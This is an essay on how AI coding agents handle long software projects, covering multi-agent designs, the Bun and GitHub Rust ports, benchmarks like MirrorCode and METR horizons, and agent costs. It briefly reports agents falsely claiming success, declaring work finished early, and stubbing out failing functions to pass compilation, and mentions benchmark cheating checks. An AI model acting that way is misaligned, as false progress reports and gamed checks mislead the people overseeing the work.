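|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 10 weeks | 8.5 weeks |
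| 2.5 times | 5.8 weeks | 4.3 weeks |
| 10 times | 3.7 weeks | 2.2 weeks |
| 100 times | 3.1 weeks | 1.6 weeks |

With a mode like Anthropic's, the company would pay double for tokens and finish this project in 5.8 weeks instead of ten, or 1.7 times as fast. That could be well worth the extra money if a team of engineers is waiting for the result. Once the model is ten times as fast, halving the waits would save 1.5 weeks, more than twice what another tenfold increase in model speed would save.

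The 30% in this example is only an assumption. In Newman's hunt for the fault in Google's search system, the share was far higher.

Sometimes the wait is for the model itself. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who worked on o1, has pointed out that models that think for a long time slow down AI research, because researchers have to wait hours for each result. If a run takes four hours, a researcher sees two results in a working day. Running many experiments at once helps, but researchers often need the result of one to decide what to try next. A model that runs 2.5 times as fast would cut the four hours to about an hour and a half. But if developers use the extra speed to have the model do 2.5 times as much thinking, each run still takes four hours.

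### Dividing a program among agents

The weekly reminders in the to-do application need a table, a form, an email job and an editing page. If each takes an hour, one agent needs four hours. Three agents need two, because they can build the form, the job and the page at the same time once the table exists. A thousand agents would also need two hours. If the table stores the wrong kind of time, all three agents build on it, so the mistake is in three places before anyone has tested one of them.

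Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI agents, had hundreds of agents try to build a web browser from scratch to find out whether ten times as much compute would produce ten times as much useful work. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes what went wrong, and Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* explains the design in more detail.

A single agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, lost track of its task and repeatedly reported success when it was far from finished. Lin then gave a group of agents equal status and a shared file in which they claimed tasks. Each agent had to lock the file before changing it, so that no two would take the same task. Agents held the lock for too long or failed to release it, and twenty of them got about as much done as one to three would have.

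Lin then replaced the lock with a check that rejected an agent's change if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This reduced the congestion, but with nobody in charge, the agents chose small, safe changes, and none took on the hard parts of the browser.

Separate roles worked better. In the first version, a planner wrote the plan, an executor handed out tasks to workers, and a judge decided at the end of each cycle whether to continue. Each cycle took as long as its slowest worker, and a plan made entirely in advance could not adapt to what the workers found. Lin tried having the executor do the planning too, but with so many duties it stopped handing out tasks, did the coding itself and declared the job finished too early.

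In the final design, a root planner is responsible for the whole project and writes no code. It can pass part of the project to a subplanner, which can divide that part again. Workers take one task each, in their own copy of the code, and never communicate with each other. When a worker finishes, it sends the planner that set the task a report covering what it did, any concerns, and where it departed from the instructions.

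Lin attributes the improvement to ownership, since every part of the browser now has an agent responsible for it. Less waiting probably helped too, because workers no longer queue for a shared file or depend on each other's progress. Lin also removed an "integrator", an agent that checked and merged everyone's changes, because hundreds of workers were queuing for it.

Lin relaxed the rule that agents could commit code (save it to the shared version) only if it had no errors. Under that rule, one typo could stop the whole system while many agents rushed to fix it and got in each other's way. After the change, the code almost always contained a few errors, but their number stayed roughly constant because other agents soon fixed them. This is good evidence that small errors need not multiply over a long project, at least when a compiler or test reveals them.

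### How good was the browser?

The agents ran for about a week, made up to about 1,000 commits an hour, and wrote more than a million lines of code in 1,000 files. Lin reports that the browser was almost entirely runnable, but that Cursor expected flaws and never meant it for outside use. He doesn't measure how well it displays web pages, so the line count is better evidence of how much the agents wrote than of how good the browser is. His claim that the system scales linearly is also about tokens rather than working features.

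The most serious fault was the architecture. The agents first built a simple browser without JavaScript, the language behind most interactive web pages, and its architecture turned out to be unsuitable for a full browser. Lin blames the original instructions, which the agents had followed faithfully. The instructions had other gaps. When told to implement web standards, agents spent time on features that hardly anyone uses. They paid little attention to speed until people explicitly asked for it and enforced time limits.

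In a later run with better instructions, the agents split the program into many self-contained packages. This badly broke the code at first, but within a few days it was coming together again. A group of agents can recover from a bad early decision once someone has identified it. The new structure also reduced compile time, which had become the main bottleneck when hundreds of agents shared one machine's disk. The system then worked several times as fast.

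Cursor also used long-running agents on its own product. In just over three weeks, the agents replaced Solid, the framework behind its interface, with React, adding 266,000 lines of code and deleting 193,000. The new code passed the automated checks but still needed careful review when Lin wrote about it. Cursor had already merged a smaller project that made video rendering 25 times faster.

### Many small teams or one large one?

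In the study of parallel teams mentioned earlier, Wang and colleagues found that a manager made teams worse. They gave agents running Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model, twelve automatically scored tasks, such as speeding up code for graphics chips and writing a computer-checked proof. Every agent worked for 12 hours. In the standard team, ten agents with no leader shared a forum where they posted what they had tried and how it scored.

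The best of ten such teams, each with ten agents, beat the best of 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks. On the proof task, the best team scored 54.8 out of 100 and the best separate agent scored 19.0. Ten teams of ten also beat a single team of 100 by 8% to 30% on all four tasks where the researchers tested the larger team.

A short calculation explains most of this. If scores follow a bell curve with average *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, the best of *N* attempts has an expected score of

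$$\mu + a_N\,\sigma$$

where $a_N$ is about 1.54 for ten attempts and 2.51 for a hundred. On a task that involved classifying the nodes of a network, separate agents averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, so the best of 100 should score about 82. Teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5, so the best of ten should score about 92. Having ten times fewer attempts costs the teams little, because $a_N$ grows so slowly, while their higher average counts in full. A single team of 100 gets only one attempt. Its members also tend to copy whichever solution is ahead, so they explore less.

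On nine of the twelve tasks, the formula correctly predicted whether teams would win. It does badly when many attempts fail outright, and the researchers had only ten or eleven teams per task, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

On the same network task, the researchers also tested whether a second agent can replace extra time. Letting one agent work for 12 hours instead of 6 raised its average score by less than a point. Two agents working together for 6 hours cost the same as one working for 12, but raised the average by 5.4 points.

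When the researchers replaced the forum with a manager that assigned all the work, teams did worse than separate agents on all three tasks they report. Cursor, by contrast, had found that agents without a hierarchy avoided the hard work. The tasks may explain the difference. A piece of graphics code is small, so any agent can copy the fastest version and improve it. In a browser, someone has to decide which parts to build and make sure they fit together. The managers also worked differently. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, workers waited for the manager and could learn of each other's findings only through it, which resembles the integrator that Cursor removed more than the planners it kept.

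Wang and colleagues note that choosing the best team would be a separate problem without an automatic score. For a large program, the developer would also have to pay for ten versions and throw nine away.

### A compiler with a demanding test

Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, chose a project for which good tests were easier to find. He had agents write a C compiler, a program that translates C source code into instructions a processor can run. C has had an official standard for decades, and many existing C programs can be used to test a new compiler. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the compiler from scratch over nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of $20,000. It has 100,000 lines and can build version 6.9 of the Linux operating system for three families of processor.

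Carlini set the goal and built the scaffold, tests and feedback that let the agents continue without him, which was a large part of the human work. The resulting compiler had flaws that he tried and failed to fix. According to *Link* (2026), a blogger's summary of the project, it also compiles the databases SQLite, Postgres and Redis, but cannot produce the 16-bit code that x86 PCs use to start up.

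Chris Lattner, who created the compiler toolkit LLVM and the programming language Swift, reviewed the code. According to Willison's (2026) summary, Lattner was generally impressed and thought that design and long-term maintenance matter more when AI automates the writing of code. Few people are better qualified to judge a compiler, so his review is stronger evidence of quality than the number of lines.

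### Bun in eleven days

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) explains how Jarred Sumner used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to move all 535,496 lines of Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. Bun, which Sumner created, runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Zig leaves programmers to release memory by hand, and memory mistakes kept causing crashes in Bun. Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes before the program runs. Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun.

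Sumner made the main decisions. He chose to port everything at once and keep the old architecture, so that the Rust code would look almost like a line-by-line translation. He then spent about three hours working out with Claude how each pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust, and Claude wrote up the results as a guide. Agents also went through every data structure to determine when the program should release its memory. Sumner checked these instructions himself and tried them on three files before having agents port all 1,448.

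The old program specified what the new one had to do, and Bun already had a thorough test suite, which made 1.39 million checks on one version of Linux. The tests were written in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, so they worked on both the old and new versions of Bun.

At the peak, about 64 agents worked at once. For each change, one agent wrote the code and at least two others checked it for faults. The reviewing agents saw the changed code but not the reasoning behind it, so they were less likely to be swayed by a flawed justification. In one case they found code that released memory while another component still needed it, an error the compiler had missed.

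The project went wrong several times, and Sumner usually responded by changing the agents' instructions. Two minutes into the full run, agents were disrupting each other's work with commands that put files aside or reset them, so he banned those commands. Later, when he asked for code that compiled, some agents replaced the functions that caused errors with empty ones. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that took a paragraph to justify, and the problem stopped within hours.

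He watched the agents for most of the 11 days, read much of the new code alongside the old, and made sure the tests were actually running before he merged the result. The agents wrote 690 million tokens and read about 78 billion, over 90% of them from the cache, at a cost of about $165,000. A single agent writing 60 tokens a second nonstop would have needed 133 days to write that much. Most of the time saved came from running agents in parallel, which was possible because the old program's design already determined how the files fit together.

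By July, Sumner knew of 19 faults that the port had introduced and the tests had missed, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, an instruction inside a certain kind of check always runs in Zig, but in the Rust equivalent it is left out of the version that users receive. One such instruction tracked files for automatic page reloading, and its absence broke reloading for some projects.

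Another fault more closely resembles the planning errors that worry people about long projects. An agent had put in a temporary number, with a comment that a later phase would replace it with the right one, but no later phase did. The temporary number lowered the limit on stored filenames from 8.4 million to about 270,000, which some real projects exceeded.

After merging the code, the team continued with security reviews and automated bug searches. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, switched to the new Bun on June 17, about five weeks after the merge. In July, Sumner still had not made the Rust version Bun's standard release, although he reported that it was slightly faster and fixed 128 old bugs.

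### GitHub took the slower route

GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting company, did a similar job in a very different way. It moved the software that runs its Copilot coding agent from TypeScript to more than 800,000 lines of Rust. In the company's account, *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026), Stephen Toub, the engineer who led the work, estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two. According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026), the migration took about three and a half months, roughly $120,000 in tokens and about three weeks of Toub's own time.

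The team replaced one component at a time in the live product. Downie (2026), in *Making the migration affordable*, describes how Toub divided the work among separate agent sessions, each with its own copy of the code. One component took 15 sessions. The existing end-to-end tests, which check the whole product as a user would experience it, ran against the new code throughout. The port consisted of 128 proposed changes. While it was under way, the company put out 135 releases and the rest of the team kept adding features.

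People did more of the work than headlines about one engineer suggested. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, points out that Toub's teammates reviewed the work and built the connections that let other programs use the new software. Others helped make the two languages work together during the migration. But no person read all 800,000 lines, so GitHub, like Bun, relied heavily on its tests.

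Bun's Rust version has about 780,000 lines, so the two ports were nearly the same size. Their token bills were also of the same order of magnitude, but GitHub's port took nine times as long. The model's writing speed probably explains little of the difference. GitHub chose to keep a working product at every step, with people reviewing changes and colleagues altering the same software, and faster token generation would not save the time this takes. In return, GitHub never had to switch to a million lines of new code at once. Sumner chose speed and did much of the checking afterwards.

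At both companies, the agents had a working program to copy. Engineer's Codex argues that this is why rewrites suit agents so well, although agents tend to miss undocumented behaviour in the old program. A new product is harder because its developers often don't know at the start what it should do. They find out by trying a version and changing their minds. A team of agents can build that version much sooner, but people still need time to use it and decide what is wrong with it.

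## How large a program can a model now build with a generous budget?

The agents at Bun and GitHub could read the code they were replacing. In MirrorCode, a benchmark that Epoch AI and METR developed, an agent can run the old program and read its documentation but can't see its source code, so it has to decide how to organise the new program. This is closer to building from scratch, and the budgets are large enough for an agent to work for days.

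### Copying a program from the outside

According to its main page, Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* benchmark aims to find the largest software project that AI can complete on its own. It has 25 target programs that people operate by typing commands, including Unix utilities, compression tools, bioinformatics software, and interpreters, which are programs that run other programs.

The agent gets the documentation, some example inputs and a copy of the original program that it can run but not read. Its own version has to print exactly the same text as the original, including error messages. To copy a program that counts words, an agent might run it on an empty file, a file with accented letters and a file that doesn't exist, then write code that prints the same output in each case.

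Each target has hundreds to thousands of tests, and Epoch AI hides about a third of them from the agent so that it can't pass them all by storing a table of the right outputs. For scoring, Epoch copies the agent's code to a separate environment that doesn't contain the original program, so the new program can't call the old one. When Epoch told agents to cheat in a trial, none succeeded with the current scaffold.

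An agent solves a task only if its program passes every test. A program with a 99.9% chance of passing each of 2,000 independent tests would pass them all about 14% of the time. Real tests aren't independent, because one fault often breaks many of them, but a mistake in one obscure command is enough to fail the task.

The scaffold gives a single agent a command line, a text editor and a tool that scores its code against the visible tests, and it uses compaction. It has no planner or team of workers, so clever organisation explains little of the results.

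### Sixteen thousand lines in fourteen hours

Epoch's main example is gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with more than 40 commands and about 16,000 lines of code. Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model from the first half of 2026, rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. Epoch believes an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. At 40 hours a week, that would make the model about 6 to 49 times as fast.

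The best AI versions of gotree passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests, so strictly speaking the model failed. The test they missed covers a rarely used command for editing date annotations, and Epoch's description of the result as near-perfect seems fair. The estimate of how long the work would take a human is more doubtful, because it is a judgment rather than a measurement and the top of the range is more than eight times the bottom.

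*MirrorCode* (Rein, 2026) presented the preliminary results in April as evidence that AI could already handle some coding jobs lasting weeks. Two months earlier, METR had put the 50% time horizon of the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours. The two findings conflict less than they seem to. If METR's curve has the same slope as in the earlier ten-hour example (*β* = 0.86), a model with a 12-hour horizon completes 16% of two-week tasks and 3% of 17-week ones, so a few successes on very long tasks are to be expected. Copying a program also suits agents unusually well.

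Copying an existing program suits AI models because they can run the original to settle any question about what the new one should do. For example, an agent copying a to-do application with weekly reminders could set the clock to the last Sunday of October, when European clocks go back, and see that a reminder set for nine still arrives at nine. An agent building the first version of that application would have no original to test, so it would have to think of the clock change itself or ask someone who knows.

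The program is also small enough to fit in the agent's context window. At about ten tokens a line, its 16,000 lines come to 160,000 tokens, and the window holds 1 million. The agent's history of commands and test results is much longer and is handled by compaction. Success on gotree is therefore good evidence that an agent can keep working long after its history has outgrown the window, but weaker evidence about programs whose code doesn't fit.

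Memorisation may also have helped, because the targets are open-source programs whose code the models probably read during training. Epoch screened for this and found that AI rebuilt several programs that models showed no sign of having memorised, and failed on some that they had. This suggests that success did not depend mainly on memorisation. Epoch accepts that it may still have contributed, but expects the ability to carry over to code that models have never seen.

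Finally, the tests check only what a program prints. MirrorCode gives two programs with the same output the same score, even if one is much harder to change. The score therefore doesn't measure how easy the new gotree would be to maintain. METR has found that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program scores it.

### What a $10 limit would have hidden

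Many coding benchmarks stop a run after $1 to $10, even when the task would take a person weeks. If spending on the gotree run was even over time, $10 would have covered the first 33 minutes, and a benchmark with that limit would have recorded a failure. Some older results about what models can't build may therefore reflect the researchers' budgets.

One run on one of MirrorCode's largest programs lasted 19 days without human help and cost $2,600. Epoch mentions it to illustrate the cost of a serious attempt, not as a success, but 19 days is still a remarkably long time for an agent to work alone. The run cost about $137 a day, while the gotree run cost $251 in 14 hours, so running time is a poor guide to how much computation an agent has used.

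Epoch's current leaderboard uses only the 15 medium and large programs. Each model builds each program in two languages, usually Go, which is common, and Ada, which is rare. It makes three attempts at each version, or 90 attempts in all. Each attempt can use up to 10 billion tokens and run for up to seven days. The 19-day run would have exceeded the time limit.

If nearly all of those tokens were cached text billed at Claude Fable 5.2's price, an attempt that used its whole budget would cost about $2,000. Ninety such attempts would cost $180,000, slightly more than the entire Bun port cost. Few research groups can spend that much to test one model, which probably helps explain why tests of this size are rare.

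A model's score is the average share of its attempts that pass every test, so a model that builds a program once in six attempts gets a sixth of the credit for it. This score measures reliability better than a single success does, and no model has fully solved the benchmark yet.

Comparing the leaderboard's scores with those in Epoch's original paper can't show how much of the progress comes from larger budgets, because the programs, languages and time limits differ too. The paper used all 25 programs and more languages, set no time limit, and mostly gave attempts 1 billion tokens, a tenth of the leaderboard's budget. Running one model on the same programs under both budgets would be a cleaner test.

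The gain probably depends on why the agent failed, as it does with repeated attempts and long runs. A larger budget should help an agent that ran out of tokens with ten commands still to write, but not one that treats an unfinished program as complete.

### Why did ProgramBench get a score of zero?

In the first tests of ProgramBench, another 2026 benchmark about rebuilding programs, no model fully rebuilt any program. As in the other benchmark, the agents start with a program they can run and its documentation, so the two results seem at first to contradict each other.

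Differences in design could explain much of the gap. MirrorCode gives agents example tests and a tool that runs them, so an agent can check which behaviour counts and how much work remains. In ProgramBench, the agent has to decide what to try and when it has tried enough. ProgramBench also includes far larger targets than gotree, such as the database SQLite and the video software FFmpeg, which teams of experts have developed for decades.

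Because only a complete rebuild counts, a score of zero can also mean anything from a program that barely runs to one with a single fault. Even Claude Opus 4.7's gotree would fail under such a rule. Stronger models have appeared since the first ProgramBench tests, so the zero may not reflect what the best models can do now.

The contrast between the two is still relevant to planning. An agent that can see a list of failing tests can work through them one by one. Without the list, it first has to work out what the finished program should do. People who commission software rarely have such a list.

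### METR's longer tasks

Unlike ProgramBench, METR's tests have become too easy for the best models. In June, METR (2026) used 38 of its hardest software tasks to look for an upper limit on Claude Mythos 5's ability. The model solved some that no public model tested by METR had solved before, and METR concluded that the tasks were not hard enough to set a limit.

A horizon becomes very uncertain when a model nears the end of the task list. Suppose ten 20-hour tasks decide the result. A model that solves five of them has a 50% horizon of 20 hours. If it solves one more, METR's curve, again with a *β* of 0.86, moves the horizon to 32 hours. One lucky run or one badly written task can make that difference.

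In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, forecast the longest 50% horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. Her median guess was 24 hours, and she gave an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, and Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast already looked much too low. But she didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because there are few very long tasks and their human times are more often guesses.

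METR responded with an update, which Kinniment and colleagues published on November 20, 2026. It includes longer tasks, and the best models can now complete ones about a working week long. Faisal, citing the news site The Information, names OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as one of these models and reports that the length of task the best models can complete has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth in a year. Cotra described slower growth between 2019 and 2025, when the length doubled a little less than twice a year, or grew somewhat less than fourfold.

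The working-week horizon METR measured is at the top of Cotra's range, though METR used different tasks. It is presumably a 50% horizon, METR's usual headline figure. If 80% horizons are still four to six times shorter, as Kwa and colleagues found for earlier models, the 80% horizon would be 7 to 10 hours, or about a working day. That figure is more useful to a company that wants a project finished reliably.

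In its standard tests, METR limits agents' tokens and time, runs six attempts at each task, and checks afterwards whether the budget was large enough. People also review runs in which an agent may have cheated to get a good score. Both checks involve judgment, and they matter more for longer tasks, which take more tokens and time to attempt and offer more opportunities to cheat.

The human times have also become weaker evidence. Faisal reports that most of those in the new suite are estimates. Measured times are hard to get because METR would have to pay several qualified people for two weeks each to time a two-week task properly, and some of them would fail. A one-week horizon therefore largely means that a model can do tasks that experts think would take a week.

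### Work that nobody can mark automatically

Some of the new tasks call for judgment. In one, models designed evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR (2026) had used what appears to be the same kind of test on Claude Opus 5.5 in September, with conceptual arguments that people had already rated.

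According to Newsroom America's summary of a report by MIT Technology Review, models' evaluation designs were "clearly below the bar" a year ago, in METR's words, and Opus 5.5 is now "borderline above the bar". A design can pass the bar and still be of no use, because a research group has limited time and would rather run a few excellent evaluations than many adequate ones. Similarly, a company builds only one architecture for a piece of software, so a model that usually proposes acceptable designs may still be less useful than an engineer who occasionally has a very good idea.

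In METR's June test, Claude Mythos 5 occasionally misread subtle instructions in difficult tasks. On an open-ended research task, it also judged poorly which measures of success to focus on and which information mattered most. METR thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research and development projects lasting several weeks.

A large budget may make planning errors like these worse. An agent that chooses the wrong measure of success can spend a week improving its score on that measure, while passing every test and appearing to make good progress. The agents that built Cursor's browser had a similar problem when they implemented web features that hardly anyone uses.

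Models have kept improving quickly on tasks where a program can check the work. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on such tasks. METR based this judgment mainly on a version of a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible, and on information from Anthropic. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, though METR approved the final text.

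Reinforcement learning is a plausible cause of the gap between the two kinds of work. It works best when a computer can check success easily and immediately, but nobody knows whether a research direction or the architecture of a large program was a good choice until much later. The main question METR's update leaves open is how far skill at checkable work carries over to such choices. METR has only a few tasks that test such judgment, and Matt Putz, who contributed to the update, expects trends on this kind of work to remain hard to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticised claims about AI, welcomed the more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

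### How well does human time measure difficulty?

Time horizons rest on the idea that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's earlier suite of 228 tasks by separating a task's difficulty from its length. In their model, an AI with ability *α* succeeds at a task of difficulty *θ* with probability *p*, where

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta\,\theta$$

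They then write the difficulty of each task as

$$\theta = f(\log_2 T) + \text{family effect} + \text{task effect}$$

Here *T* is the human time, and *f* is a curve that converts it into difficulty for AI. The family effect covers what a group of similar tasks has in common, and the task effect covers what is specific to one task. If human time were a perfect measure of difficulty for AI, both effects would be zero.

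Nguyen and Fithian found that the time a task takes humans predicts its difficulty fairly well, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where the relationship is flat. Their estimates also predicted success on tasks left out of the calculation better than METR's method did. They don't dispute the exponential growth in time horizons.

The family effect reduces the evidence behind each horizon. The 228 tasks belong to only 79 families, and a model that can do one task in a family can often do the others. METR would therefore learn much less from adding ten variations of one long task than from adding ten unrelated ones. Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing charts of *f* and of the full success curves alongside the horizons, particularly as benchmarks add longer tasks. A flat stretch like the one they found could also exist between one week and one month, where there is far less data to reveal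 it.

Human times are also biased, because METR averages only the times of people who succeeded. This average probably understates the difficulty of a task that half the people failed. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failures raised models' time horizons by 28% to 47%.

Another bias could affect the growth rate. If METR's strongest contractors did the hardest tasks, their times would understate how long those tasks take a typical professional. Because newer models are the ones that solve these tasks, their horizons would be too low, and real progress would be faster than the chart suggests. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

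### From test tasks to employees' requests

A more serious criticism is that horizons on test tasks greatly exaggerate what models can do in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared these horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published about tasks inside their own companies. The 80% horizon on those tasks was about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google. The same models' estimated horizons on METR's tasks were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

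Naam argues that benchmark designers favour tasks that a machine can mark, and so leave out much of the mess of real work. METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than most jobs. In its original study, it found that agents did worse on messier tasks. It expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. OpenAI reports that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks.

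Part of the gap may arise because METR and the companies measure different people's time. METR times newcomers to a project, who took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers in its small comparison. If the companies' figures refer to employees who know their projects, they need to be multiplied by about that much to be comparable with METR's, as in the last column of the table.

| Company | 80% horizon on employees' tasks | Estimated 80% horizon on METR's tasks | Employees' tasks converted to METR's scale |
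|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 16 minutes | 9 hours | 1.3 to 4.8 hours |
| Google | 9 minutes | 6 hours | 45 minutes to 2.7 hours |

After the conversion, METR's tasks give horizons about two to eight times as long as employees' tasks do, which is still a large difference but much smaller than 33 or 41 times. The conversion is rough because it is based on a handful of repairs to METR's own code, and other companies' projects may need more or less background knowledge.

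Naam also discusses the objection that some employees' tasks were impossible, which could matter a great deal at the 80% success level. If 15% of requests can't be completed as written, a model has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% are impossible, any model's 80% horizon is zero, however capable it is. Benchmark designers remove such tasks, but an engineer who receives one usually asks what the person wanted, a useful skill that neither figure measures.

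Naam has a stronger case when he says that forecasts should use data from real work wherever it exists. He complains that Anthropic has published much less of this data than OpenAI has, so the comparison leaves out some of the strongest models.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's index of general AI capabilities. Epoch is a research organisation, so its tasks are probably closer to METR's judgment tasks than to rebuilding gotree. A long software project includes both kinds of work, and the people running it have to decide what the program should do before an agent can check that it works as intended.

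## Does a model's work cost less than an engineer's, task for task?

Epoch AI believes an engineer would need 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild gotree, the program that Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt for $251. At $120 an hour, that engineer would cost between $9,600 and $81,600, so the model cost at most 2.6% as much. But this was one near-complete success on a project that suits agents well, so it doesn't show what models usually cost or whether their work gets more expensive as tasks get longer.

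In *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, an interview recorded in September 2025, Filan raised the concern that if a one-minute task costs $1, a two-minute task $2 and a four-minute task $4, a model might one day be able to do a month's work but cost more than hiring a person for the month. David Rein, a researcher at METR, replied that METR's scaffold limited agents to about 8 million tokens, which for the longer tasks cost at most a tenth of what an expert would charge. He didn't have exact figures, partly because caching makes the cost harder to calculate, and he expected very long tasks to become expensive as models learned to make better use of extra computation.

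### From a time horizon to an hourly price

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord asked how the hourly cost of AI agents was changing. He defined hourly cost as the spending needed to reach a model's 50% time horizon, divided by the length of that horizon. An agent that needs $20 to reach a two-hour horizon costs $10 an hour, however quickly it finishes.

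Ord had reason to suspect that the hourly cost had risen. In the seven years since GPT-2, models had grown about 4,000-fold, and the number of tokens they generated per task had grown about 100,000-fold. Together, these increases meant 400 million times as much computation per task, before any savings. Horizons had grown only a few thousandfold, from a few seconds to a few hours. For the hourly cost to stay level, better algorithms and cheaper chips would have had to cut the price of that computation by a factor of roughly 100,000. They may have, but few people had checked.

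METR's own spending can't show whether a model's work costs less than an engineer's, because METR runs each model until its performance stops improving and sometimes spends many times more than it needs to. Ord therefore used a chart that METR published with its GPT-5 results. It plots the horizon each model reaches against the spending allowed per task.

Both axes of the chart are logarithmic. With *c* for the spending per task and *h* for the horizon it achieves, the hourly cost is *r* = *c*/*h*, so

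$$\log h = \log c - \log r$$

Every fixed hourly cost is then a straight line with a slope of 1, and lower costs lie further to the left. For each model, Ord drew the one of these lines that just touches the model's curve. They touch where the model's hourly cost is lowest, which he calls its sweet spot. Doubling the spending more than doubles the horizon before that point and less than doubles it afterward.

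Ord describes the cheapest point as where diminishing returns set in. Strictly, the return on each additional dollar starts to fall somewhat earlier, but it stays above the average return on the dollars already spent until the cheapest point.

METR's headline horizons come from much further along the curve, where it is nearly flat. Ord marked the start of this region with a saturation point, where the slope has fallen to one tenth, a threshold he admits is somewhat arbitrary. At that point, an agent needs 10% more money for a 1% longer horizon, and doubling the spending lengthens the horizon by only about 7%.

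### What Ord found

At the task lengths where they were cheapest, the models cost between $0.40 an hour (xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and $40 an hour (OpenAI's o3). A human software engineer cost at least $120 an hour, so every model was cheaper than a person at some task length, most by a wide margin.

The models became much more expensive near the limits of their ability. Grok 4 cost $13 an hour at the start of its final plateau, over 30 times its lowest hourly cost. The table gives Ord's figures for two OpenAI models and the spending per task that those figures imply.

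| Worker | Length of task | Cost per human hour | Spending per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45 minutes | $13 | $10 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours | $120 | $240 |
| o3 | 1.5 hours | $350 | $525 |
| Human engineer | 2 hours | $120 | $240 |

By these figures, extending GPT-5's horizon from 45 minutes to two hours multiplied its cost by about 25. On two-hour tasks, it cost as much as an engineer and would still fail about half the time.

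Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, both at their cheapest points and at their saturation points. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially. If they were, METR's trend would partly reflect spending that could not keep growing. He compared the leading models to Formula 1 cars, which show what is possible but not what is practical. He expected real use of AI agents to fall further behind METR's trend.

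### Doubts that Ord raised himself

The most expensive models in the chart were OpenAI's, and METR had estimated their prices from o1's. Ord found the large gap between OpenAI's models and the others puzzling, and thought the true costs might be several times lower. If GPT-5's true cost were a third of the estimate, its two-hour tasks would cost $40 an hour instead of $120. A similar METR chart that uses tokens instead of dollars shows a smaller gap, which supports his suspicion.

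Some curves also jump at the very end, because certain models gave no answer until the last available moment. Those models were presumably making progress while their curves looked flat, so it is hard to tell where the curves level off.

Ord compared models with different horizons. He did not plot hourly cost against release date or calculate a trend line, and newer models were not always more expensive. Grok 4 came out a year after the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and was more capable, but the two had the same lowest hourly cost.

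Ord's later remarks were more cautious than the essay's conclusions. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* in February 2026, he said he had found only weak evidence of a noisy trend. In *All of Toby_Ord's Comments + Replies*, which gathers his posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, he wrote that he had used only part of METR's cost data. He thought it was enough to raise the question but "not to really answer it".

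In a separate exchange on the forum, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, pointed out a problem with the chart, and Ord agreed. Each point shows what an agent had finished by the time it had spent a given amount under a much larger spending limit, so the chart doesn't show the best a model can do for that amount.

METR told its agents their token limit, so an agent with millions of tokens left had little reason to hurry. A developer who wanted a two-hour task done for $5 would tell the agent, which might then skip some experiments and submit its answer sooner. In a review of ways to measure ability against spending, METR (2026) notes that one long run, cut off at different points, is comparable with separate runs on different budgets only if the agent's behaviour doesn't depend on what it expects to happen later. The chart therefore probably understates how well models perform on small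 budgets.

### What successful runs cost

*Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling*, from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, takes the opposite view to Ord's. A comment on it links to a detailed reply to Ord, published in 2026 on the discussion site LessWrong and on Redwood's blog.

Ord and the reply's author agree that the cost of running a model on tasks at the limit of its ability has risen. They disagree about whether it has risen faster than the cost of paying a human to do the same tasks. If an engineer earns $120 an hour, a model that completes a one-hour task for $3 costs 2.5% as much as the engineer. A later model that completes an eight-hour task for $24 also costs 2.5% as much, although its bill is eight times as large. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) credits Greenblatt with the point that even a new model's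 high costs need to be compared with the cost of human labor.

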